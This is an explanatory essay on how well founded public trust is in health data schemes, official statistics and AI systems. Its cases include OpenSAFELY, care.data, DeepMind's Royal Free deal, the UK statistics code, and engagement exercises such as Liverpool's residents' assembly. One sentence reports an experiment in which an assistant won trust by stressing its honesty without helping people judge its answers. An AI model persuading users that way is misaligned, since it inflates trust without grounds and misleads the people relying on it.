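A researcher who wants to know whether diabetes makes Covid-19 more dangerous first writes an analysis program and tests it on made-up patient records. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records, inside the secure systems where they are already stored. The researcher gets back only summary tables, which are first checked to make sure they do not identify anyone. OpenSAFELY publishes the program and keeps a public log of every analysis.

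Few patients will read the log, and fewer could follow the code. But a journalist could look for analyses unrelated to the stated purpose, and a statistician could look for mistakes. Patients can benefit from these checks without making them, just as users benefit when a minority of them judge regulators by their record. The public still has to trust OpenSAFELY on some points, such as whether the log is complete and the stored records are secure.

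In 2021, three citizens' juries, small groups of the public who hear evidence before giving their views, considered OpenSAFELY and two other schemes for sharing data in the pandemic. They supported OpenSAFELY most strongly and saw it as the most transparent and secure of the three. The jurors had learned how each scheme worked, so their support was better informed than most survey answers, but people who know only the name might react differently. In DSIT's 2024 survey, secure research environments of this general kind did not make data sharing more popular.

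### What did people know, and what could they do?

The table compares the four cases on points that affect whether trust can be well founded.

| Case | Were the limits and risks disclosed? | Could outsiders check? | Could people refuse? | Did anyone answer for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data | The leaflet left out the risks | Poorly, as it was unclear who would get the data | Yes, but with difficulty | NHS England suspended and then closed the programme |
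| Royal Free and DeepMind | No | Only after journalists investigated | No, as nobody told patients | The regulator found a breach, but the patients' claim failed |
| Horizon | No | Defendants lacked access to the records of faults | No, branches had to use it | Only in part, and many years late |
| OpenSAFELY | Yes, with public methods and code | Yes, through the code and log | Researchers did not ask each patient | The log makes it possible to trace a faulty analysis to its authors |

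In these three failures, distrust seems to have corrected mistakes fastest where people could act on it, though the cases differ in too many other ways to prove that the right to refuse was the reason. Care.data stopped within weeks of the leaflets, because patients had heard about it and could opt out. The Royal Free's patients could do nothing until a journalist discovered what had happened, five months after the first records left the hospital. Subpostmasters knew at once that Horizon's figures were wrong, but the convictions went on for about 16 years because those in power trusted the system, or claimed to.

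The two cases also differ in who was harmed by the mistake. NHS England wrongly assumed that people would trust it and lost its own programme, but when the courts wrongly trusted Horizon, it was the subpostmasters who lost their homes, their savings and in some cases their freedom. An institution that suffers no harm from overtrust has little reason to check whether its trust is calibrated, and a presumption that computers work correctly removes one of the few occasions when it would have to.

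OpenSAFELY did not ask each patient for permission either, so consent alone does not explain why it did better than care.data. People could see what OpenSAFELY was doing, whereas with care.data they mostly had to rely on assurances. But OpenSAFELY also began in a pandemic, when the benefits of research were obvious, and its purpose was narrower. A scheme with equally open code and a plan to help insurers set premiums might have met as much resistance as care.data.

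### The NHS Federated Data Platform

A newer dispute concerns the Federated Data Platform, which links information that NHS organisations hold in separate systems. For example, hospital staff scheduling an operation can see in one place what the patient needs and which theatre is free. In November 2023, NHS England gave the contract to a group led by Palantir, an American software company. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that each hospital trust controls its own version of the platform, and removes names and NHS numbers before it shares data nationally, and that the platform does not copy everything into one central database.

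Most of this has been public, unlike the Royal Free's agreement. Some of the objections concern Palantir more than the software. Critics ask whether the company's activities and values fit with those of the NHS, and whether the NHS will find it hard to change supplier. A patient could believe that the platform schedules operations very well and still not want Palantir to run it, so figures on shorter waiting times would not address her objection.

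People also disagree about whether the platform works. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'*, reported that, according to NHS figures, one of the platform's tools had cut delays by as much as 28%. That figure is the best result rather than the typical one, so many hospitals could have seen little or no improvement.

Two parliamentary committees recommended ending Palantir's NHS contract at its first break point, in March 2027. On 16 November 2026, the government instead announced that it would extend the contract to 2029 and open the competition for its replacement before then (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Foxglove, which campaigns against Palantir's role, saw a possible step forward but objected that ministers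 could have ended the contract at once (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, which could provide the kind of evidence both sides lack. Its final report is due in 2029. The competition for the next contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, so ministers may choose the new supplier before they can read the report.

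## Do published principles of good practice make trust better founded?

DeepMind promised never to link the Royal Free's records to Google accounts, but the contracts contained little or nothing to hold it to that promise. Many organisations publish similar promises as principles of good practice, which are standards for how they will collect data, build systems and answer for the results. Whether such principles give people good reason to trust an organisation depends mostly on what holds the organisation to them.

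### From a principle to a penalty

A bus company's app might record where passengers get on and off, while its website states that the company respects their privacy. Any company could publish that statement, whatever it did with the data. It helps passengers only as the start of a chain like this one.

| Link | What the bus company does | What can happen without this link |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | States that it respects passengers' privacy | It deletes journey records on time, but no promise covers the faces that its new cameras record |
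| Specific commitment | Promises to delete every journey record after 30 days | It keeps records for five years and still claims to respect privacy |
| Evidence | Publishes the age of its oldest record each month | Passengers have only its word |
| Independent check | Lets an auditor search its computers on a day she chooses | It deletes the records from one database and keeps a copy in another |
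| Consequence | Pays £50 to each passenger whose records it kept too long | The auditor finds the same breach every year and nothing changes |

One weak link can make the others nearly worthless. Suppose half of all bus companies keep records too long, and the other half are honest and always pass the audit. If the audit catches 90% of offenders, then out of 100 companies, 50 honest ones and 5 offenders pass, so a company that passes has a 91% chance of being honest. If the auditor only reads the company's own report and catches 10% of offenders, 45 offenders pass and the chance falls to 53%, which is barely above the 50% that passengers would have guessed without any audit.

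The chain also supports trust only in what it covers. A passenger who has read a thorough audit of deleted journeys has no more reason than before to think the fares are fair.

### Why vulnerability is evidence

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks "more trust" is the wrong aim and argues that organisations should offer evidence of trustworthiness instead of asking for trust. The statistician David Spiegelhalter writes that this places the responsibility firmly on the authority. Although the bus company cannot decide whether passengers trust it, it can delete the records and make it easy for others to check whether it has.

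In a passage quoted in *Trustworthiness of statistical inference* by the statistician David Hand (2021), O'Neill argues that people can place or refuse trust intelligently only after they have judged whether others are trustworthy "in specific matters". An advertising campaign with smiling drivers encourages passengers to trust without first making that judgement.

She also suggests looking at whether people make themselves vulnerable to others, which she calls "very good evidence that you are trustworthy". Hand describes this as an organisation giving others the power to penalise it if it does not do what it promised.

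The £50 payment shows why this can work. Suppose a careful company accidentally keeps the records of 2% of its passengers too long. The payments cost it an average of £1 per passenger. A second company plans to keep everyone's records and sell them to advertisers for £5 per passenger. If it made the same promise, it would owe £50 per passenger, far more than it earned from the sales. Only a company that means to delete the records can afford the promise, so making it is good evidence of that intention.

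But this assumes that passengers find out. If only one breach in 20 is discovered, the second company pays an average of £2.50 per passenger and still makes a profit of £2.50, so it can publish the same promise as the careful company. Hand quotes Spiegelhalter's point that the evidence must also be "usable", meaning that other people can check it.

In 2020, Spiegelhalter and several colleagues applied similar thinking to public communication, out of frustration with the untrustworthy numbers politicians and commentators were using in the pandemic. Their five rules were to inform people, not persuade them, to give a balanced account without false balance, to acknowledge uncertainty, to be upfront about the quality of the evidence, and to pre-empt misunderstandings. An official who admits uncertainty and weak evidence gives critics their best arguments. This may lower trust, but if the evidence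 is weak, trust in it should be low.

### Honest people with bad data

O'Neill was writing about people and institutions, and most codes of practice also concentrate on how people behave. Hand argues that this is not enough, because trusting a scientific conclusion also requires trustworthy data and analysis. During the pandemic, 16,000 confirmed Covid-19 cases failed to download because people did not know about a file size limit in early versions of Excel, so the figures were wrong even without dishonesty.

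Hand extends the idea of vulnerability from people to methods. He considers a method trustworthy if it would very probably expose a false claim. Suppose the bus company claims that its new system predicts arrival times better than the old one, and the new system was closer to the truth on 65 of 100 days. If the two were equally good, the new one would win on 65 days or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the claim survived a serious risk of failing. If the new system had won on six days in a ten-day test, the result would mean little, because an equally good system would do at least that well 38% of the time.

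These percentages are p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the claim is false. Some statisticians have called for restrictions on such tools because people often misuse them. Hand thinks restrictions would not address the cause of the misuse and would take away a means of building well-founded trust. He also warns that a p-value depends on the other assumptions of the analysis, so a single result is never conclusive.

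The honesty of the people using the method still matters because it affects what the method can show. A company that tried 20 useless prediction systems would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passed the usual 5% significance test. If it published only that one, outsiders would see an impressive result and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

Hand distinguishes between using a p-value to measure the strength of evidence and comparing it with a threshold, such as 5%, to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a particular purpose. Certificates and quality badges work like thresholds. They are easy to use, but they don't show whether a product barely passed or passed easily.

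### The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics

Britain's official statistics come closer than most things to having the whole chain. The law requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish a code of practice. The current edition, *Code of Practice for Statistics* 3.0 (autumn 2025), has three pillars and ten principles, each with a short list of dos and don'ts.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Principles | Something it rules out |
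|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | People and organisations | Show integrity, lead responsibly, be transparent, manage data responsibly | Holding back figures because they make uncomfortable reading |
| Quality | Data and methods | Prioritise quality, be rigorous, be open about quality | Assuming that quality stays the same |
| Value | Usefulness to society | Be relevant, be clear, be accessible | Guessing what users need |

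The first pillar is called "trustworthiness" because of O'Neill. According to a blog post from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Authority's regulatory arm, nobody can force others to trust them, but they can repeatedly show that they are honest, reliable and competent. The Code uses "trustworthiness" only for people and organisations. All three pillars contribute to trustworthiness in the wider sense of how far something deserves trust, and the second covers much of what Hand thought other codes neglected.

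Anyone can adopt the principles, including charities and companies. Producers of official statistics must also meet ten more detailed standards. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, a summary of the changes, these producers now have to publish a statement of how they comply. DSIT (2026), for example, has published one. Outsiders can check such a statement, but it is still the department's own account. The new edition also has three standards for anyone in a public body who quotes figures in public, including ministers and their advisers.

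The regulator assesses a set of statistics against the standards and, if they meet them, gives them a badge as "accredited official statistics". It can withhold the badge until its requirements are met. When NHS England asked for an assessment of its figures on waiting times for cancer patients, after new waiting-time standards came into force in October 2023, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) set four requirements that NHS England had to meet first.

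The Office for Statistics Regulation can also take the badge away. It suspends accreditation if the producer could fix the problem within 12 months, and cancels it if not. According to its *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation*, the regulator's greatest concern is that the badge will give users "misplaced confidence" in bad statistics, which is overtrust. Producers can ask the regulator to remove the badge but cannot remove it themselves, and the regulator publishes the letters.

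The loss of status can last anywhere from days to years, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Cancelled or suspended accreditations*. One month's UK trade figures regained their status after a week in June 2014, while statistics on the construction industry took more than four years to regain it. The Retail Prices Index lost its status in March 2013 and is still listed as being without it.

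### How the Labour Force Survey lost its badge

The Labour Force Survey, which asks households about their work, is the main source of Britain's official unemployment figures. By 2023, its response rate had fallen below 15%, from 48% a decade earlier, according to Reuters' *UK regulator raises concerns about labour data quality*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) switched to an experimental method at short notice, and the regulator criticised how it had explained the change. On 14 November 2023, the employment figures lost their accreditation.

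A low response rate is a warning that a survey's figures may be wrong, but it doesn't prove that they are. The survey can still be accurate if the one household in eight that answers resembles the other seven, but it will overstate unemployment if people with jobs are harder to catch at home. The regulator applied this reasoning to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which lost its accreditation in July 2022. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Maintaining and restoring quality* reports that the survey regained it in October 2024 because ONS had shown that the sample was about as representative as before the pandemic.

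The Labour Force Survey fared worse, and many other statistics depended on it. *OSR's statement on the Labour Force Survey derived estimates*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation, lists 14 sets of statistics that lost their badge as a result. Some had little obvious connection with jobs, such as those on smoking, personal well-being and healthy life expectancy. Few readers of a report on smoking would have known that it relied on a labour survey, so the loss of the badge warned them of a problem they could hardly have discovered themselves.

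But the check caught the problem only after a decline that had lasted years. The response rate for July to September 2023 was 12.7%, and the figures still had their badge, so an economist who relied on the badge that summer would have overtrusted them.

The badge has since become misleading in the other direction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes a clear recovery, with a response rate of 21.3% in early 2025 and levels close to those before the pandemic by the end of that year. The regulator nevertheless changed the status of 20 sets of statistics, including the survey's own and others that rely heavily on it, from "suspended" to "cancelled". In *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, a published letter to ONS, the head of the regulator explained that the decision did not reflect concerns about quality. ONS was concentrating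 on a replacement survey and was not seeking to regain accreditation for the old one. Someone who saw the label without reading the letter would think that the survey had got worse.

The survey does not yet support detailed regional analysis. In May and June 2026 it also lost about 1,200 household interviews because of a mistake in allocating telephone interviewers, a fall of 19% in the affected part of the sample. ONS itself announced the mistake and warned that July's figures would be less reliable. This is the sort of openness O'Neill has in mind, and it allowed users to trust July's figures less without losing trust in the rest.

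The case also raises a doubt about how independent the check was, because ONS and its regulator both belong to the UK Statistics Authority and sit under the same board. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (September 2026) described a "toxic culture" at the top of ONS around the time the data became unreliable. The regulator did criticise ONS in public, but the MPs criticised the board and the Cabinet Office for failing to take appropriate action. The chair of the board and the National Statistician both stepped down during the inquiry.

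According to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026), the Authority accepted the findings in November and agreed with the government to revisit how ONS is led. Earlier reviews had already recommended this. So the Code worked best when a body outside the statistical system could also ask questions. That body had powers and a public platform that the bus company's passengers would lack.

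### Instruments for AI

Duenser and Douglas cite an analysis of 36 sets of AI principles, which found eight common themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Almost nobody would object to any of these, and a company could agree with all eight without changing anything it does.

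Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the American national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, propose a more specific approach in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*. Their model is meant to help users calibrate their trust in an AI system for a particular task. An expert who knows the system scores it on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). The system must meet every requirement of a level to earn it.

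Their first example is ChatGPT with GPT-4, now an old model, which answers nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks whether countries comply with non-proliferation agreements. Their second is PhaseNet, a set of models that detects the arrival of seismic waves in recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | Question behind it | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well do we know its accuracy on this task? | 2 | 3 |
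| Bias and robustness | Do we know when its results go wrong in a systematic way? | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Can users understand how it reaches its results? | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Does it resist misuse and protect users' information? | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Can the intended users work with it easily? | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT had done well on general science questions, but there were almost no public tests of nuclear science, so it got only level 2 for performance. It got level 1 for transparency because outsiders could not examine its internal workings. PhaseNet scored higher for performance because its developers had tested it on the task itself and estimated the uncertainty. Users can expect it to find about 80% of the wave arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points.

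A high score for performance means that people know how accurate the system is, not that it is accurate. A system that careful tests had shown to be right 55% of the time could get level 3. A user needs to know the system's accuracy to calibrate her trust, but she must not mistake the score for a measure of that accuracy. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria are subjective. They demonstrate the scoring on two systems, but that cannot show whether seeing the scores helps people calibrate their trust.

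Other instruments rely on people in particular roles. In 2019 the Royal Statistical Society and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries published a joint guide to ethical data science. It gives their members sensible advice, and professional bodies can discipline members who behave badly. But Hand (2018) points out in *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World* that no single profession is responsible for data science. Someone who builds a tenant-scoring system may belong to neither body and hold no professional licence that could be revoked.

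The UK government has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. A record sets out what the tool does, why the body uses it and how staff oversee it. Even this basic information is valuable to people in Amira's position, who may not know that a system has scored them. But a reader cannot tell from the record whether it is accurate, and won't find any record of a tool if the body using it never filled in the form.

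AI companies have published documents about how they want their models to behave, including Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Anyone with access to a model can give it a difficult request and compare the response with the document. Both companies have shifted from detailed rules towards explaining their reasons, although each has kept some firm limits. This may lead to better behaviour in unforeseen situations, but it makes a breach harder to prove. For example, a rule never to recommend a dose of medicine would be easy to test, but almost any answer could be defended under an instruction to weigh its benefits against its harms.

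| Instrument | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| UK statistics code | Published assessments, letters and lists of lost accreditations | How producers behave between assessments |
| Data science ethics guide | What members ought to do | Whether a particular data scientist does it |
| Algorithmic transparency record | How a public body describes its tool | Whether the description is right, and whether other tools lack a record |
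| Trust Calibration Maturity Model | Any published tests behind the scores | The scorer's judgement and any unpublished tests |
| Certification label | What the certifier tests and whose label it has withdrawn, if it publishes this | How carefully it did the tests |
| Constitution or Model Spec | Whether the model follows it in the cases they try | How the company trains the model, and how it behaves in other cases |

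Only the first of these has a public record of failures and their consequences. The companies' documents could support a similar record if an independent body tested the models against them and published every breach. Until a law or contract requires this, each company largely decides for itself whether it has done what its document promises.

### Do principles and labels change trust?

Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Of these, 108 dealt with transparency and explainability, 23 with accountability and only 8 with people's ability to contest a decision. Researchers have therefore paid much more attention to what an organisation reveals than to what happens when it fails.

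Many of the papers assumed that transparency builds trust, but few tested this. In some studies, explanations made people more willing to trust AI, while in others transparency reduced trust. In the calorie experiment, an assistant gained trust by stressing its honesty without helping people judge its answers, which shows that claiming to follow a principle can persuade people without making their trust better founded. Real safeguards may also fail to increase public support. DSIT found that secure research environments did not make data sharing more popular.

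A label can raise average trust without helping people tell sound systems from dangerous ones. Suppose people rate their trust in two health apps, one sound and one dangerous, at 50 out of 100 each. A label that both makers can buy raises both ratings to 60. With a different label, which only the sound app can earn, that app's rating rises to 65 and the dangerous app's falls to 40. The first label raises average trust by 10 points and the second by only 2.5, but only the second helps people tell the apps apart, by opening a 25-point gap between their ratings. An experiment that tested the labels on sound apps alone could make them look equally useful. To find out whether a label improves calibration, researchers have to include systems that do not deserve it.

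The statistics code offers a rough natural test, because some official figures have kept their quality better than others. The CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* asked a panel of experts in September 2026 how confident they were in different ONS statistics as a basis for economic policy. About three-fifths had high confidence in consumer prices, while half had low or very low confidence in the labour market figures, which had lost their accreditation. Their trust therefore had good resolution, but only 18 experts answered, and people who work with the data may have noticed the problems without the regulator's help.

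The 2023 figure for trust in ONS among the general public was very high, but it measured trust in ONS as a whole, so it does not show whether the warning about one survey reached anyone.

Enforcement may even make an organisation look less trustworthy. Duenser and Douglas note that people can interpret good behaviour as a response to the rules rather than a sign of good character. If the bus company deletes its records, passengers may conclude that it only wants to avoid paying £50. This hardly matters for the records, which are gone either way, but it matters for anything the auditor doesn't inspect, because there passengers would still have to depend on the company's goodwill.

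### Reassurance without enforcement

Critics suspect that published principles are often meant only to reassure. Hand's account of the purposes of ethics codes gives this suspicion some support. He lists guidance in difficult situations and benefits to the public, but also "reassuring customers, the public, and others about an organization's integrity". Among the purposes of professional codes, he cites showing that a profession deserves autonomy from outside regulation. A code can achieve both of these aims without preventing any harm, and it may do so more easily if it contains no commitment that anyone could break.

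A published principle that no one enforces can leave people worse off than no principle at all. A passenger who finds nothing about privacy on the bus company's website might turn off the app's location tracking. If she reads that the company respects her privacy, she may leave it on because she wrongly assumes that the company is audited and would be penalized for breaking its word.

Hand replies that principles can help where precise rules can't. Data science is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to foresee every case, and legislators usually respond to problems that have already occurred. People need guidance in the meantime, and each field then has to turn it into specific instructions. Published principles also give the public something to judge an organisation by. If the bus company sells data about its passengers' journeys, a journalist can quote the principles on its website,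 and the company will find it harder to argue that it did nothing wrong.

This is a good defence of starting with principles, but it does little to defend an organisation that published its principles years ago and still has no specific commitments. A practical test is to ask when an organisation's principles last required it to do something difficult. The statistics regulator can answer this, since it removed accreditation from 4 sets of statistics in 2023/24, 16 in 2024/25 and 23 in 2025/26. ONS's household wealth figures were among the more prominent to lose accreditation. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) set ONS five requirements for regaining it, after a review found that falling response rates and a lack of investment had damaged the underlying survey.

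The regulator sees the increase in removals as in some ways healthy, because it shows that people are taking the Code seriously. It could equally mean that the statistics are getting worse, and both may be true. All but two of the 16 removals in 2024/25 resulted from the Labour Force Survey and a related survey, so one failure accounts for most of that year's rise. The causes were more varied in 2025/26, when five removals followed a change in who produced the figures. The total is therefore a poor measure of either honesty or declining quality, and users have to read the reasons for the removals.

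Losing accreditation is also a mild penalty, because producers can keep publishing the statistics under a different label. If unaccredited statistics become normal, losing accreditation will have little effect on producers. The Royal Statistical Society's *Code revision consultation response* records the society's impression that the share of official statistics without accreditation has risen markedly over time. The regulator granted only seven new accreditations in 2025/26.

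In November 2026, the producer of a report on adult social care in England asked the regulator to cancel its accreditation, and in *Ed Humpherson to Andrea Prophet* (2026) the head of the regulator agreed. A request like this can be a good example of accepting vulnerability, since the producer draws attention to its shortcomings. It can also be a way to avoid the cost of meeting a standard. Users can tell which it is if the producer explains what is wrong with the figures, which uses they are still good enough for, and when it expects to fix them.

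## Does public engagement build well-founded trust?

Most published principles come from the organisations that have to follow them, or from their regulators. Some public bodies now ask members of the public to help write such principles, or to discuss a planned system before anyone builds it. These are forms of public engagement, which ranges from leaflets to assemblies that meet for several days. Governments often hope engagement will raise trust. It could also make trust better founded, if people learn what a system can do or if the organisation changes its plans after listening.

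### The deficit model

Early public engagement consisted mostly of explaining technology to people. According to what researchers later called the deficit model, people reject a technology because they know too little about it and will accept it once they have the facts. Emily S. Rempel, who studies public engagement with government data use, traced the history of this idea with Julie Barnett and Hannah Durrant in 2018. They quote a summary of it: "to know science is to love it". Its supporters assumed that no rational, informed person could object to anything scientists endorsed, including nuclear power, chemical pesticides and chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to be destroying the ozone layer.

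The model fails because people can object to a technology for reasons other than ignorance. Imagine a council that wants to link school, housing and benefit records to predict which families will soon need a social worker. One father opposes the plan because he thinks the council will publish the list of families, and a good leaflet could correct him. Two women also oppose it, but neither lacks any facts that a leaflet could supply. One writes prediction software and knows the system will flag some families wrongly. Her neighbour thinks the system would work well, but doesn't believe a council should make predictions about families at all.

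By the 1990s, many researchers were criticising this top-down approach, according to the handbook chapter *Forms of engagement*. NHS England still relied on it two decades later in its leaflets about care.data.

Information does matter, though. Ipsos MORI's *Public dialogue on the ethics of data science in government* (2016) reports on a UK government dialogue in which many participants could not at first see why anyone would use computer analysis to make policy. Real examples made them more open to the general idea, but did not guarantee support for particular projects or necessarily change how they weighed the benefits and risks. So participants did have a gap in their knowledge, and filling it made them better able to judge without necessarily making them agree.

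### When the aim is to raise trust

In the 1990s, the British public lost confidence in official assurances about "mad cow disease" and genetically modified crops. By 2000 the House of Lords was describing a crisis of trust in science. Scientists and officials began to consult people as well as inform them, and by the mid-2000s, exercises meant to build trust in nanotechnology were common.

Critics objected that the organisers still saw the public as the problem and the technology as sound, though they now thought the public trusted too little rather than knew too little. Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, quoted by Rempel and colleagues, wrote that "the deliberate attempt to manufacture trust can look deeply untrustworthy".

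An organisation can have other reasons to consult people. The political scientist Daniel Fiorino distinguished three motives, and the council could have any mix of them. An instrumental motive would be to avoid a row in the local newspaper. A substantive motive would be to improve the system. Residents may know, for example, that children miss school whenever the council cuts a bus route, so absences are a poor sign of trouble at home. A normative motive would be the belief that families have a right to a say in what happens to their records.

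The critics are right about the danger, but engagement can lead to well-founded trust even when the motive is selfish. A council that only wanted to avoid a row might hear so many objections to sharing the list with the police that it dropped the idea, and residents would then have better grounds for trust than before. The motive matters more for what the council does next, because a council that wanted calm will count the meeting as a success if people go home calm, even if the plan hasn't improved.

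### Five propositions

For their 2018 paper, Rempel and colleagues looked for lessons in earlier engagement on nanotechnology, fracking, hydrogen energy and other technologies, because little research existed on engagement about data. They searched three databases and drew common themes from 49 articles, stopping when new articles produced no new themes. They reduced 12 themes to five and developed a proposition for government from each. The last column of the table applies these to the imaginary council.

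| Theme in the literature | Proposition | What the council might do |
|---|---|---|
| How organisers define "the public" | Consider the many different publics who might take part | Invite families who already have a social worker |
| The deficit model | Do not assume that information will lead to acceptance | Expect some people to read the leaflet and object |
| Trust and trustworthiness | Find out what trust depends on, through trustworthy practice | Ask what makes residents wary, and put it right |
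| How aims shape methods | Make deliberation robust, critical and ongoing | Meet again once the system has run for a year |
| Imagined futures | Go beyond privacy and consent | Ask whether families want predictions at all |

The third proposition, that the "contingencies of trust" often lie outside the project officials want to discuss, bears most directly on calibrated trust. In the 2014 consultation on linking government records, people's worries about data seemed to stem from low trust in government generally. News about Edward Snowden and Julian Assange also seemed to have persuaded people that no data could be truly secure.

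The council might similarly discover that its residents' trust is affected by whether the police can see the list and by a leak from the housing office two years ago. It could then bar the police from the list and repair the housing office's security. Or it might discover that residents trust nurses, and put a picture of a nurse on the leaflet. Both responses use what the council learned about trust, and both might raise trust by the same amount, but only the first gives residents a better reason to trust. The second half of the proposition, about trustworthy practice, is therefore essential.

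Rempel and colleagues doubt that publishing information alone counts as such practice. Open data can help people hold a government to account, but most people lack the skills, time or money to analyse it. They also point out that the UK government had already paid for several studies of public opinion about data. These studies recorded opinions but gave no one influence, and they could not make up for bad practice elsewhere, such as the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind.

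The propositions are sensible, but the evidence behind them has limits. Rempel and colleagues conducted a narrative review, in which researchers select and interpret important work, rather than a systematic one. They did not formally assess the quality of the articles, and they added some on a team member's advice. They disclose that they misspelled "communication" in the database search, so they may have missed relevant work. They included some international research, mostly American, but centred their argument on the UK. They did not test whether following the propositions leads to better-founded trust in an organisation.

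### Inside the 2016 dialogue

The 2016 dialogue shows how hard the propositions are to follow. The government commissioned Ipsos MORI to consult the public while it was writing an ethical framework for its own use of data science, meaning the combination and analysis of data in new ways. Ipsos MORI recruited 88 people on the streets of London, Taunton, Sheffield and Wolverhampton for two days of workshops, where ten experts helped with the discussions (Ginnis, 2016, *Engaging with the public on data science*).

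Participants considered real and hypothetical projects. Some were mild, such as using restaurant reviews to help decide where to send hygiene inspectors. Others were much more provocative, such as matching health records with visa data to find people living in the UK illegally. The limits participants set varied from project to project. For example, they found it more acceptable to use data about individuals for personalised careers advice than for improving public transport.

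A separate online survey of 2,003 people found that 47% were comfortable with the government exploring new uses of data science, while 31% thought it should not, because of the risks to privacy.

Emily Rempel observed the dialogue while working on it with the Government Digital Service. In an early blog post, *The machines are all around us*, she wrote that the question was how engaging citizens could improve data science, not how to get more people to agree to it. In another, *The Problem of Public Engagement, Public Policy and Public Data* (2016), she still expected the dialogue to lead to real change, but she had noticed that people could discuss only what the organisers had described to them. If the organisers presented biased data as a major risk, people talked about biased data. The organisers also could not ask whether the government should pursue "data-driven policy", because participants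 had no influence over that.

Her later judgement was harsher. Rempel, Barnett and Durrant (2019), in *The hidden assumptions in public engagement*, studied the dialogue by taking part in it. They borrowed the idea of a "hidden curriculum" from research on education. Pupils learn algebra from the official curriculum, but they also learn from the way a school runs, for instance that they should wait for permission to speak. Rempel and colleagues looked for similar unstated lessons in the dialogue and identified four themes:

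- **An imagined public.** The organisers pictured a public that was neither very critical nor very supportive, and used this picture to find and engage participants.
- **Unofficial aims.** The official aim was to include the public in developing ethical rules, but underlying aims, such as counteracting people's fears, overshadowed it.
- **Different meanings of "engagement".** For some of those involved, it meant creating interest in data science, and for others it meant including the public.
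- **Pressure on the report.** The interests of those with a stake in the dialogue, particularly the government's hopes for a positive report, influenced the final text.

How organisers imagine the public matters most for the result, because it affects who takes part. Ipsos MORI's survey classed 22% of adults as "data wary", so a representative group of 88 would have included about 19 of them. Organisers who look for moderate people might end up with five. They would hear mostly moderate views and could honestly report that the public is moderate. The missing people would also have been the most likely to point out a serious flaw. Ipsos MORI did set quotas for participants' attitudes to government, but quotas can guarantee critics a place or limit their number.

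The published report shows some of this. Many participants dismissed a project outright if they disagreed with its purpose. In its diagram of their reasoning, Ipsos MORI warns that this can happen "before a genuine assessment of benefits and risks takes place". But someone who refuses to let immigration officers search health records, because sick people might then avoid doctors, has already made a genuine assessment. The survey also asked people to imagine working in a government team that used data science to solve problems, and told them that the team would fail to achieve its aim if they chose to take no action.

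The official report does include findings that ran against the government's hopes. It records the 31% who opposed new uses of data and states that information does not guarantee support. The 2019 study also covers only one dialogue, and researchers looking for different themes might have found them. But the study draws on first-hand knowledge of how the organisers worked, which readers of the official report could not have.

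It is hard to tell whether the dialogue changed the framework. Ipsos MORI recommended clearer guidance on transparency, project outcomes and what counts as a robust analysis. Ginnis, who worked for Ipsos MORI, wrote that officials and outside experts would use the findings to improve the framework's first version, which the government launched the same day. The final report came too late to shape that version, though officials may have heard the findings earlier. According to the government's own account, *Data dilemmas* (2016), the framework was meant to help people "feel confident to innovate with and use data". That is a reasonable aim for civil servants, but a framework can achieve it without stopping any bad projects.

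### Liverpool and other recent exercises

Emily Rempel later ran an exercise herself. In March 2025, 59 residents of the Liverpool City Region met for four full days to discuss what trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation would look like there. The organisers recruited them through a random mail-out, according to Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025). The residents wrote a charter of 11 principles. Public Digital's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly* reports that they were concerned about privacy and security, but their top principle was that data should benefit the public. This fits the fifth proposition, because an exercise confined to privacy and consent might never have revealed that priority.

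An evaluation published by the Civic Data Cooperative (2025) judged the assembly very successful. Participants were confident that the charter broadly reflected local people's feelings. But a charter records what people agreed on at the end, so it cannot show how much anyone's views changed or whether their trust became more accurate.

The charter has had some effect on institutions. The regional NHS data programme signed it on 3 July 2025, the day it launched, according to Data into Action's *Public and patient perspectives on non-traditional health data uses*. HDR UK's *Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative* describes a shared data platform, still in development, that the charter's principles will govern. Emily Rempel is quoted in the University of Liverpool's *First-of-its-kind AI Charter to drive responsible data sharing in Liverpool City Region* (2025) as saying that the charter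 sets "standards and guidelines that we expect people and organizations to abide by".

Organisations can sign up to the charter by sending an email, according to the Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* (2025). A signature alone is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a careless company can send the same email as a careful one. It would be much better evidence if a signatory had dropped or redesigned a project because of the charter.

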